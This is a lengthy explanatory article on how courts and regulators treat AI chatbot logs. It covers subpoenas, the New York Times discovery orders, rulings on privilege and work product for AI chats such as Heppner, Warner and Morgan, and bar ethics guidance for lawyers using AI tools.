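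OpenAI also encourages litigants to seek data from the user first. Under the rules for civil requests it published in April (OpenAI, 2026), it may object if the requester has not exhausted efforts to get the data from the opposing party. In the US, it accepts only demands from two California courts, or out-of-state demands that a California court has processed. It says it will notify users before disclosing anything, where this is legally possible and appropriate.

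Alpha Tech Lending, a New York company, and other plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the chats of John Recchio, the company's former president, whom they are suing over a competing business. Recchio has no lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare his case. The subpoena covered all the prompts, uploads and answers he had used to draft his court filings, and any that mentioned the plaintiffs or the lawsuit. The plaintiffs argued that the chats would help them test the basis and accuracy of his claims. Recchio called the subpoena a fishing expedition.

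Justice Rhonda Fischer of the Nassau County Supreme Court blocked the subpoena in *Assini v Hayward* (2026) on 4 June 2026. New York law protects material prepared solely in anticipation of litigation, unless the other side shows a substantial need for it and cannot get an equivalent without undue hardship. Fischer followed a federal ruling from Colorado, *Morgan v. V2X*, which held that people representing themselves can expect some privacy when they prepare a case with AI, even though they know a company stores what they type. The plaintiffs had relied on the Heppner ruling, in which a federal judge refused to protect the defendant's exchanges with Claude.

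The decision helps people who are preparing their own lawsuits, but it would not protect a reporter's interview notes or a doctor's record of a consultation, because those are not prepared for litigation. Fischer did not mention the Stored Communications Act, so it is unclear whether the Act would have blocked the subpoena on its own. She also left room for a later court order to require the records. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Rick Ostrove, said they intended to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

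A provider is less able to refuse to hand over chats when it is the defendant. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. At an emergency hearing days later, Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of the man's chat logs within the week, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

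### The New York Times and other people's chats

The largest dispute over stored chats comes from a copyright case. The New York Times, other news organisations and a group of authors are suing OpenAI in a federal court in New York for using their work without permission. They want ChatGPT's logs because the logs show how often the chatbot reproduces their work or answers questions about the news.

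On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order overrode OpenAI's deletion schedule and users' decisions to delete chats. If a lawyer deleted a chat about a client from his personal account that June, OpenAI had to keep it. OpenAI told customers that the order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to API customers with zero data retention. It objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations and that users expected deleted chats to disappear. A district judge upheld the order.

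The court lifted the order in October 2025, according to Creative Collaboration's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025), but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

By then, the two sides were also arguing over which logs the plaintiffs could see. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the plaintiffs asked for a sample of 120 million in July 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million, after running them through software to remove personal details, and the plaintiffs accepted but kept the right to ask for more. In October, OpenAI instead proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. The next day, the plaintiffs asked the court for the full sample.

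The plaintiffs also wanted the chats that seemed irrelevant because OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original, so the newspapers' experts wanted to measure how often people use ChatGPT for news. To do that, they also needed to see the chats unrelated to news.

OpenAI argued that handing over the chats would expose a huge number of people for little benefit. It told the judge that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, and that chats deserved the same treatment. The newspapers replied that a protective order already barred anyone with access from disclosing the material without permission, and that their lawyers and experts had followed it for two years. Only those lawyers and experts would see the logs.

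On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. Both judges accepted that users had a real privacy interest, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and the protective order were together enough to protect it. Stein also agreed that chats reproducing none of the plaintiffs' work could be relevant to fair use. He found no authority requiring the court to choose the least burdensome method.

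OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which a court protected people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded. Stein rejected the comparison because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, and nobody disputed that OpenAI stored them legally. Half a year later, the Supreme Court was more protective of users in *Chatrie*, holding that people do not give up their privacy against the government by using ordinary phone services. But that decision is about police searches and doesn't bind a judge managing evidence in a civil case.

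Some lawyers thought that OpenAI's privacy argument was aimed mainly at the public. Ryan Kriger, who teaches at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected so much data (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, 2025). His criticism of how much OpenAI stores is fair, but it doesn't help a user whose chat is in the sample.

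The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to Anderson Kill. One of the newspapers' experts is very unlikely to read a particular lawyer's prompt and recognise the client, but the lawyer cannot withdraw the prompt.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, in sets of 78 million and 10 million. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as recently discovered. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that they date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, so they may show more copying than later chats. Wang told the two sides to agree on how to remove users' personal details. The two orders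 together cover 108 million logs, close to the 120 million the plaintiffs first requested.

In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding tools that could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A provider facing such accusations has a strong legal reason to keep chats, even if its users want them deleted.

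### Britain and the European Union

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland through an Irish company. Irish police need a judge-authorised order under Irish law to get even a user's name from that company, whereas American investigators can get a name from OpenAI's US company with a subpoena. OpenAI generally expects police from other countries to go through their governments, for example under a mutual assistance treaty, though it may sometimes accept a foreign demand directly. The EU's 2023 regulation on electronic evidence was due to let authorities in one member state send orders directly to a provider in another from August 2026.

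British users deal with OpenAI's American company because its Irish company does not cover Britain. British police can seek chats through a treaty request, which is slow, or under the 2019 agreement between Britain and the United States, which lets each country's authorities send orders directly to providers in the other.

Private litigants who want a European user's chats must serve their demand on the Irish company under Irish law and cross-border rules. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, lets companies share personal data to meet legal demands, though it is stricter than American privacy law in most respects. American investigators may also be able to obtain chats stored on European servers, because a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it.

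## Does using an AI assistant forfeit legal privilege?

Someone who uses an AI assistant can lose legal privilege in the United States, but this doesn't happen automatically. In 2026 judges mostly protected chats that people had used to prepare a lawsuit. But Judge Jed Rakoff in New York rejected a claim of attorney-client privilege. These are trial-court rulings, which other courts do not have to follow. As of June, no appeals court had considered the question, according to *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026).

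### Two protections and how to lose them

In the federal courts of New York, attorney-client privilege protects a communication only if it was between a client and a lawyer, they intended to keep it confidential and did so, and its purpose was to get or give legal advice. Judges apply this test narrowly because privilege keeps relevant evidence out of the case.

In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) protects work product, meaning documents that a party or its representative prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. These documents don't have to involve a conversation between a lawyer and a client, so a lawyer's notes on an interview with someone other than the client can qualify. An opponent who shows a substantial need can sometimes get this material, as under New York state law, but the rule gives extra protection to a lawyer's opinions and theories.

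People lose the two protections in different ways. Attorney-client privilege exists so that clients can speak freely with their lawyers in confidence, and a client who voluntarily tells an outsider what was said has usually waived it. Work-product protection exists so that each side can prepare its case without the other side watching. Showing work product to an outsider normally doesn't waive the protection unless the outsider is an adversary or the disclosure makes it substantially more likely that an adversary will get it. If a client shows his brother-in-law a letter of advice from his lawyer and a timeline the lawyer made for the trial, he has probably waived attorney-client privilege over the letter, but the timeline is still protected unless the brother-in-law is close to the other side.

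It is much easier to argue that a chat with an AI assistant waived attorney-client privilege than that it waived work-product protection, because the AI provider is a third party but rarely an adversary.

### Heppner's 31 documents

Prosecutors accuse Bradley Heppner, a former executive of GWG Holdings, of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used the consumer version of Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. He typed in some information he had learned from his lawyers, and later gave them the reports. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents, and the prosecutors agreed not to read them until the judge decided whether they were privileged. Heppner's lawyers conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

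Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that the documents failed at least two parts of the privilege test, and perhaps all three. The first problem was that Claude is not a lawyer. A discussion of a legal problem between two people who are not lawyers is not privileged, and Rakoff wrote that Claude not being a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim.

The second problem was confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time stated that the company collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. Rakoff also relied on Judge Stein's January order in the New York Times case, which stressed that ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

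Rakoff thought the third part, the purpose of the chats, was a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them. But since they had not directed him to, Rakoff asked only whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. He pointed out that when prosecutors asked Claude, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This is fairly weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, because people often ask chatbots for legal help despite such disclaimers. Giving the reports to his lawyers afterwards did not help either, because an unprivileged document does not become privileged when the client sends it to a lawyer.

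Heppner's lawyers had suggested that the documents were privileged because they contained information from the lawyers. Rakoff answered in a footnote that even if that information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The footnote may worry lawyers more than the main ruling because, on this view, a client who pastes his lawyer's advice into a chatbot to have it explained may lose privilege over the advice as well as having none over the chat.

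Rakoff also refused to treat the reports as work product. He reasoned that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and that Heppner had neither worked on his lawyers' instructions nor recorded their strategy. He disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge in the same district held that a party's own preparation can qualify without a lawyer's direction. As JD Supra's *Still in the Blast Zone* points out, Rakoff found that the documents were never work product, although commentators often describe this part of *Heppner* as a finding of waiver.

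A federal criminal rule generally lets defendants withhold papers they made for their own defence when prosecutors ask for them in discovery. The rule did not protect Heppner's documents because agents had seized them with a search warrant.

### The rulings that protected chats

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product. Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself, was suing Gilbarco for employment discrimination, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, denied the request because it came after the deadline for gathering evidence, and said it would have failed anyway because the material was work product. He also rejected the argument that Warner had waived the protection by using ChatGPT, writing that such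 programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. The same order protected the company's internal investigation reports from Warner.

Because the request was late, Patti's views on AI were only an alternative reason for his decision. He also did not rule on attorney-client privilege, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes.

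Archie Morgan, who was also suing an employer without a lawyer, got a fuller ruling in Colorado on 30 March. The defendant, V2X, feared he had given its confidential documents to an AI tool and wanted to know which one he was using. Morgan argued that his choice of tool was itself work product. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, agreed that a self-represented person's work with AI can be work product. She relied on the wording of Rule 26(b)(3), which covers material prepared by a party, and on a 1970 amendment that deliberately extended the protection beyond lawyers.

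The judge found that Morgan had not waived work-product protection, because an adversary was very unlikely to get his AI chats without a legal order. The two sides were fighting over such an order, but if the possibility of one ended the protection, no stored document would qualify. Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had used with V2X's confidential information, because he could not show how the name would reveal his strategy. The judge also restricted which AI tools could receive such information in future.

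The Texas Business Court went further on 3 June, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. Kris Tate, the head of the company that was suing, is not a lawyer, and the company had withheld his ChatGPT conversations as work product. Judge Grant Dorfman read them privately and held that all but a few pages of one document qualified. The Texas rule covers material prepared and "mental impressions developed" by a party in anticipation of litigation. Dorfman followed *Warner* and *Morgan* on waiver and expressly rejected *Heppner*.

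Tate's company still had to list the discovery materials it had given to ChatGPT, including any that the other side had supplied under the protective order. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) notes that the protection may cover a prompt but not the documents a person gave the tool. The list could also show that a party had broken the protective order. On 2 December a federal magistrate judge in Kansas held that a defendant who let an AI agent open a folder had submitted Airbnb's confidential files to the agent, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*.

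A magistrate judge in Florida took a middle position in a defamation suit brought by the Fontainebleau, a Miami Beach hotel, against the rabbi and media personality Shmuley Boteach. The hotel wanted his AI chats about it and its staff, and he tried to withhold all his communications with AI models as work product. According to Crowell's case tracker (2026), the court held on 21 October that work product can cover material made with AI, even without a lawyer's direction, but that Boteach had to show that each document was prepared for litigation. The judge wrote that using AI "does not automatically establish either discoverability or protection". The hotel won access to some of the chats because they could show whether Boteach meant to harm it, which bears on punitive damages, according to Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats*.

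| Case (2026) | Who used the AI tool | Type of case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heppner, New York | A defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | Criminal | No attorney-client privilege and no work product |
| Warner, Michigan | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Civil | Work product |
| Morgan, Colorado | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Civil | Work product, but he had to name the tool |
| Tate, Texas | The non-lawyer head of the plaintiff company | Civil | Mostly work product, but the company had to list the evidence it shared |
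| Fontainebleau, Florida | A defendant accused of defamation | Civil | Work product only if shown for each document; the hotel gets some chats |

### How much of the disagreement is about the law?

The rulings differ partly because the judges were considering different protections. Warner, Morgan, Tate's company and Boteach all won or lost on work product, and none of their rulings held that attorney-client privilege covers a chat with an AI assistant. If Heppner had been a civil plaintiff in Michigan, he might have kept his reports protected as work product and still lost on attorney-client privilege.

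Whether the user has a lawyer also matters. Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* partly because Heppner acted apart from his lawyers, while Morgan was both party and advocate. The National Law Review argues that *Heppner* and *Warner* are compatible for similar reasons. This seems right, since people who represent themselves are doing a lawyer's job, and even Rakoff's narrow rule might protect their notes.

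But this explanation doesn't account for the Texas and Florida rulings. Tate's company had lawyers, since companies generally can't represent themselves in court, yet Dorfman protected chats that its head wrote himself. The Florida judge also held that a lawyer's direction is unnecessary. These judges disagree with Rakoff about the law. They think work product protects a party's preparation, while he thinks it protects the lawyer's thinking. The wording of the civil rule supports their view.

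Dominguez Braswell also distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case. Justice Fischer gave the same reason when she protected John Recchio's ChatGPT logs in New York, according to The Law Reporters. The distinction probably explains less than they suggest, because Rakoff openly disagreed with *Shih*, a civil case, and might well rule in a civil suit as he did in *Heppner*. Other judges in his district are free to follow *Shih* instead.

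Why the person used AI can also decide a case. Asking ChatGPT to check a draft court filing is clearly preparation for litigation, but asking it to write a harsh post about a hotel is not, even if the hotel later sues.

### Is the assistant a third party or a tool?

The federal appeals court in New York said in *United States v. DeFonte* (2006) that a client's outline of what he wants to tell his lawyer can be privileged if he then discusses it with the lawyer. Rakoff accepted that Heppner's reports would have been closer to such an outline if Heppner had not first shared them with Claude, "a third-party". So it matters whether typing something into Claude is like telling a person or like writing in a notebook.

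Those who consider an AI assistant a third party point out that the text goes to a company that stores it, may have staff read it, and reserves the right to pass it on. Kelly and colleagues, who are fairly sympathetic to protecting chats, agree that such a tool is not the same as a word processor. An assistant also answers, and the title of the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* describes it as a conversation partner. A client who explains his case to a well-read friend and asks how to defend himself has no privilege, and a prosecutor can question the friend. Claude could have given Heppner much the same help as such a friend. Rakoff added that comparing an assistant to software wouldn't establish privilege anyway, because typing a document in an online word processor doesn't make it privileged. In his view, privileges require a "trusting human relationship",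 such as one with a lawyer whom a professional body can discipline.

Those who see AI assistants as tools reply that almost all legal work already passes through other companies' computers. A *Harvard Law Review* commentary discussed by Kelly and colleagues points out that courts don't ask whether a client lost privilege by writing to a lawyer through Gmail. Dominguez Braswell made the same comparison, adding that people often confide in chatbots without realising what happens to the information. Warner argued that the defendants' theory would remove work-product protection "in nearly every modern drafting environment", and Patti agreed with her. Word processors now have AI features built in, so under a strict rule, protection could depend on whether a client had clicked a "rewrite" button.

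Those who see AI as a tool have the better argument on Rakoff's first reason. Heppner claimed a privileged relationship with his lawyers, not with Claude, and said he had used Claude to prepare for talking to them. Notes in a notebook can be privileged even though their writer has no trusting relationship with the notebook.

Rakoff's argument about confidentiality is harder to answer. People may confide in chatbots, but this doesn't show that the provider has promised secrecy. Yet courts protect email, even though email providers also store messages and can disclose them in some circumstances. A sensible rule would therefore look at what the provider may do with the text, so the answer could differ between two accounts with the same company or change with a setting. Rakoff relied partly on Anthropic's use of chats for training, which users can now switch off, but he also relied on its separate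 right to disclose chats to others.

### Can an AI assistant be the lawyer's agent?

American courts extend attorney-client privilege to some people who help lawyers but aren't lawyers themselves. The rule takes its name from *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Louis Kovel, an accountant at a law firm that specialised in tax, had refused to tell a grand jury about a client's affairs. The appeals court compared him to an interpreter. A client who speaks only a foreign language can talk to a lawyer through an interpreter without losing the privilege, and a lawyer may need similar help to understand a client's accounts. The privilege applies if the client speaks to the accountant in confidence so that the lawyer can give legal advice, but not if the client wants accounting services or the accountant's own advice.

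Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. According to PYMNTS, the government had also acknowledged that the analysis "might be different" in that situation. Rakoff's remark was tentative and not necessary to his decision, but Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats it as an invitation to lawyers.

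The comparison with an interpreter suggests limits to the *Kovel* rule. Suppose a lawyer tells a client to upload his bank statements to an account the firm has set up, have the assistant turn them into a timeline, and send it to her. The assistant is translating the client's records into something the lawyer can use, which is close to what Kovel did. If the client then asks the assistant whether he should plead guilty, he is seeking advice from the assistant itself, and the rule may not cover that even though the lawyer set up the account.

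The lawyer should also be able to prove that she gave the instruction. In a later case that Rakoff cited, *United States v. Adlman* (1995), a company's claim under *Kovel* failed because its records did not show that an outside accountant was working for its lawyer rather than giving the company its usual tax advice. Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) recommends that clients state in their prompts that they are acting at a lawyer's direction, and that lawyers record this when listing the documents they withhold. The statement has to be true, so it would not have helped Heppner, whose lawyers admitted that he had acted on his own.

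### What about business plans?

A business plan mainly helps with confidentiality, because the contract can limit who sees the text and when the provider may disclose it. Debevoise expects enterprise versions to strengthen a privilege claim but not to guarantee it. Kelly and colleagues warn that a court should look at what the contract lets the provider do with the text rather than rely on the word "enterprise". An opponent could point to exceptions such as Anthropic's right to keep flagged text.

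An AI assistant on a business subscription is still not a lawyer, so Rakoff's first reason would still defeat a claim of attorney-client privilege if a manager, without telling the legal department, asked it whether the company had broken the law. The National Law Review wrote after *Heppner* and *Warner* that the most important case, a client with a lawyer who uses enterprise AI at the lawyer's direction, was still unresolved. The Texas and Florida rulings did not settle it, because both were about work product.

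Lawyers who write the prompts themselves have a stronger claim to protection. In 2024, a federal judge in California held that prompts written by lawyers to test ChatGPT were opinion work product, which gets the strongest protection, according to Law360's *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The lawyers had not lost that protection by putting some of the results in their complaint. In June 2026, another California judge ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to give the AI company Midjourney some data on their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, partly because work product protection covered the material, Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reported.

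Expert witnesses are an exception, even on a business service. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a climate lawsuit in Connecticut, the environmental group hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of climate science, to study what Shell knew. Her team used AI to pick which of Shell's documents she should review. According to a podcast by the lawyer Kelly Twigger, it used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's business cloud. A magistrate judge ordered disclosure of the prompts as part of the expert's method. A district judge has since held that the prompts are part of the basis for her opinions, which the rules require experts to disclose (Minerva26, *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*, 2026). The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts. The business contract made no difference because the dispute was about what an expert must reveal, not whether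 the provider could see the text.

The defence lawyer with the six pages from his client would put privilege at risk by using the consumer version of an assistant. In Rakoff's court, the other side could quote the footnote about sharing privileged information with Anthropic. If the lawyer builds the timeline himself, using a business account with strict terms, he has a much better argument that he has shown the pages only to a supplier working for him. The timeline should also qualify as his work product. He should warn the client not to paste the pages, or the lawyer's questions about them, into a personal chatbot account, because the client can damage the privilege without the lawyer knowing.

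### Britain and South Africa

English law has separate privileges for legal advice and litigation, and both depend on confidentiality. An English litigant therefore can't rely on the American rule that work-product protection usually survives disclosure to an outsider who isn't an adversary. Showing a privileged document to a few people in confidence doesn't necessarily end the privilege against everyone else, so a court would have to decide whether text typed into a chatbot is still confidential.

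Judicial guidance of 31 October 2025 told judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". A tribunal then took a similar view of what lawyers type into one in *UK and R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* [2026] UKUT 81 (IAC), where "UK" refers to an anonymous appellant. The tribunal issued the decision in November 2025 and published it on 19 February 2026, according to the Law Gazette.

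Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser who had cited a court case that does not exist, admitted at the hearing that he had pasted draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them and uploaded government decision letters for it to summarise. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal wrote that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. It said that closed tools "such as Microsoft Copilot" could summarise documents without these risks. It added that a lawyer who uploads confidential documents to an open tool should be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator.

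The hearing in this case was about whether to report lawyers to their regulators for citing false cases, so it wasn't really a test case on AI and privilege, though Carter Camerons' *The Court Gave Privilege and the Court Has Taken Privilege Away* calls it the test case. Nobody was trying to obtain Mohammed's chats, and Osborne Clarke notes that the judges were commenting on a point they had not been asked to decide. A later court could therefore reach a different conclusion, but a lawyer would be unwise to count on it.

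The decision's reasoning also has technical problems. ChatGPT is not open source, and text typed into it doesn't appear on the public internet. *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, by the barrister Peter Fields, argues that lawyers should read the decision differently once they understand what happens to an uploaded document. Microsoft also sells several products called Copilot, including a consumer version that stores conversations. The distinction between open and closed tools would make more sense if it depended on the provider's contract rather than the brand.

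Jacklin-Levin (2026) writes in *Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege* that South Africa had no definitive ruling on lawyers' uploads to AI tools by November 2026. She expects South African courts to agree broadly with Rakoff, because privilege there requires a qualified human adviser. She considers a system closed only if the provider is contractually bound to keep prompts confidential and doesn't train on them, and the organisation strictly controls access. Even then, she says, an in-house lawyer's use of the system is privileged only when the lawyer is giving legal rather than commercial advice.

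## What may a lawyer put into an AI tool?

A lawyer who pastes a client's document into an unsuitable chatbot can face professional discipline even if the text never leaks and no court asks for it. American bar associations generally let lawyers use AI tools on client material if they find out what the provider does with the text, protect it reasonably, and ask the client first when a real risk remains. They disagree about how great the risk must be before a lawyer has to ask. Their ethics opinions are mostly advisory, but they interpret binding rules such as Minnesota's, so a lawyer who ignores them risks discipline.

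### When must a lawyer ask the client?

The American Bar Association (ABA) set out the basic approach in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It was mainly worried about "self-learning" tools, which may use what one person types when answering somebody else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting information about the client's case into such a tool. This applies even if only one firm uses the tool, because it could reveal one client's secrets to a colleague who works for another. The lawyer has to explain the actual risks, including who might see the information and what they could do with it, so a general sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer does not need consent to ask a question that contains nothing about the client.

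Business accounts with the main providers now exclude training by default, so the ABA's specific reason for requiring consent often doesn't apply to them. Under newer state guidance, the need for consent depends on the remaining risk. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its trustees approved on 14 May, requires informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a tool that may present "material risks to confidentiality or security". The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) sets a stricter test under the heading "Input Is Disclosure", telling lawyers to get consent when the risks "cannot be eliminated".

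Read literally, Alabama's test would require consent almost every time, since even a good contract doesn't prevent data from being stolen or subpoenaed. California's test is easier to apply, but the lawyer must decide which risks are material, and a lawyer short of time has a reason to decide that none are.

Guidance also differs somewhat on whether consent makes a consumer chatbot acceptable. British Columbia's guidelines allow a lawyer to use a platform like ChatGPT with informed consent, according to CBA National's *Using AI to summarize client meetings*, although the magazine prefers tools that don't upload client information. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505* (2025) doesn't prohibit consumer tools but tells lawyers not to use them where they cannot reasonably assure confidentiality.

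For the defence lawyer with his client's six pages, the safest course is to use a business account and still ask the client's permission. If he wants to use a personal account that trains on chats, the ABA opinion requires him to ask, and he would have to explain that the company's staff might read the client's description of that night. Most clients who understood this would probably refuse. Alabama also recommends replacing names with substitutes, but in a small town that may not be enough to conceal who is involved.

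No Alabama rule requires lawyers to disclose AI use to clients in every case, though the state bar suggests a short notice in the engagement letter. California lawyers must consider disclosing it and must follow any client instructions that limit it.

### Checking the vendor and supervising the work

In California, reasonable efforts to protect a client's information "require more than reliance on generalized marketing assurances". The lawyer may need to read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, and sometimes consult a security expert. Alabama warns that choosing a tool without checking its data-retention policy may itself breach the duty of competence.

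Both states also expect lawyers to repeat the check. A firm that approved Claude in spring 2026 because it had zero data retention would have needed to check again in June, when Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage for its newest models.

European data protection law makes part of this check a legal requirement. Under the GDPR, a firm that has a supplier process personal data on its behalf must have a written contract that requires the supplier to follow the firm's instructions and to delete or return the data when the service ends. Britain has kept this rule. In January 2024 the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, warned them to be extremely careful not to share privileged or confidential information with AI tools. The Upper Tribunal's later remarks about "open" tools support this advice.

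Alabama's guidance compares AI to a non-lawyer assistant, so a partner is responsible for how the firm's staff use it, much as she is for a paralegal's mistakes. It recommends training new staff, having one person vet new products, and keeping a written policy that lists approved tools. In California, a junior lawyer must also refuse an instruction to use AI in a way that would break the rules.

Alabama tells lawyers to record which AI tool they used, when, what they asked, what it produced and how they checked the answer. It also warns that the other side in a lawsuit may be able to demand prompts and logs. A detailed log can help a lawyer prove that she supervised the work, but it is also another document about the client that someone could ask for. Alabama advises firms to set retention policies that cover AI logs, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

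### Agents

An AI agent, which carries out several steps on its own and can use other software, may see far more than a lawyer would paste into a chat. California points out that a firm may connect an agent to its email, client files and calendar, and that a badly configured agent could carry information from one client's case into another's. It prohibits lawyers from letting an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. The Kansas ruling on the agent that opened a folder of Airbnb's files suggests why configuration matters.

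Bar associations differ on which jobs an agent may do. Oregon's Formal Opinion 2026-208, released in February, allows agents to talk to prospective clients on conditions that include the firm keeping the information confidential, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). A proposed Florida opinion would prohibit agents from doing some other tasks, including taking depositions and negotiating claims, as Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, has separate guidelines for confidentiality, vendors, recording and agents.

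### Recording a conversation with a client

Video-call services now offer AI that records, transcribes and summarizes meetings. The New York City Bar addressed this in Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued on 22 December 2025. According to Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, a summary of the opinion, a lawyer must tell the client and get consent before an AI system records their conversation. New York's eavesdropping law allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees, so the ethical rule is stricter than the statute. People speak differently when they know they are being recorded, and the committee did not accept that an AI summary is just like a lawyer's handwritten notes, because the software first makes a recording and a transcript, even if it deletes them later.

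The opinion advises lawyers to find out where the provider stores the recording and for how long, whether the provider trains on it, whether the user can delete it, and whether an opponent could obtain it. A recording could help a client who later needs to prove that he followed his lawyer's advice, but it could also preserve a careless remark that neither of them would have written down. 2Civility, an Illinois website on lawyers' conduct, warns that lawyers who are being recorded may stop thinking aloud or admitting weaknesses in a case.

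Lawyers have much less control when the client makes the recording. The committee offers three partial remedies. The lawyer can ask the client not to record, warn the client about losing confidentiality and privilege, or state in the retainer agreement that the client's AI notes aren't an authoritative record of what the lawyer said unless the client promptly shares them for review. After *Heppner*, the warning seems most important, because a client's personal notetaker would send the whole conversation to a company under consumer terms.

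Some tools also identify speakers by their voiceprints, and the opinion lists six states with laws on such biometric data, including Illinois and Texas. In August 2026, the New York City Bar addressed AI recording of conversations with people other than clients. According to Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*, it allows such recording with permission but says that lawyers who may record don't always have good reason to.

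### Protective orders

A client's consent to putting their own information into an AI tool doesn't cover information from the other side. Companies in lawsuits often hand over personnel files, trade secrets and medical records under a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. Many of these orders predate AI assistants. Litigants used to settle AI restrictions between themselves, but two federal courts had to resolve such disputes in March 2026, as Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* describes.

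In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, local residents brought proposed class actions in Kansas over chemical injuries. The protective order already barred putting confidential documents into public AI tools, and the defendants asked the court to extend the ban to everything they handed over. The plaintiffs objected that this would make non-confidential documents more expensive to analyse. On 25 March Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell rejected the objection and found good cause for the change, according to eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools for Reviewing Discovery Materials Denied by Court* (2026).

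The court set these limits partly because uploading the documents to an open tool might violate American privacy laws and the GDPR, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026). It also thought the limits would encourage fuller disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk*. This is plausible, since a company that fears its documents will end up in a chatbot has a reason to contest the disclosure of each one. A party must also give written notice before using an AI tool on discovery material. The law firm Paul Weiss reads the ruling as confining AI use to secure, private systems even for non-confidential information.

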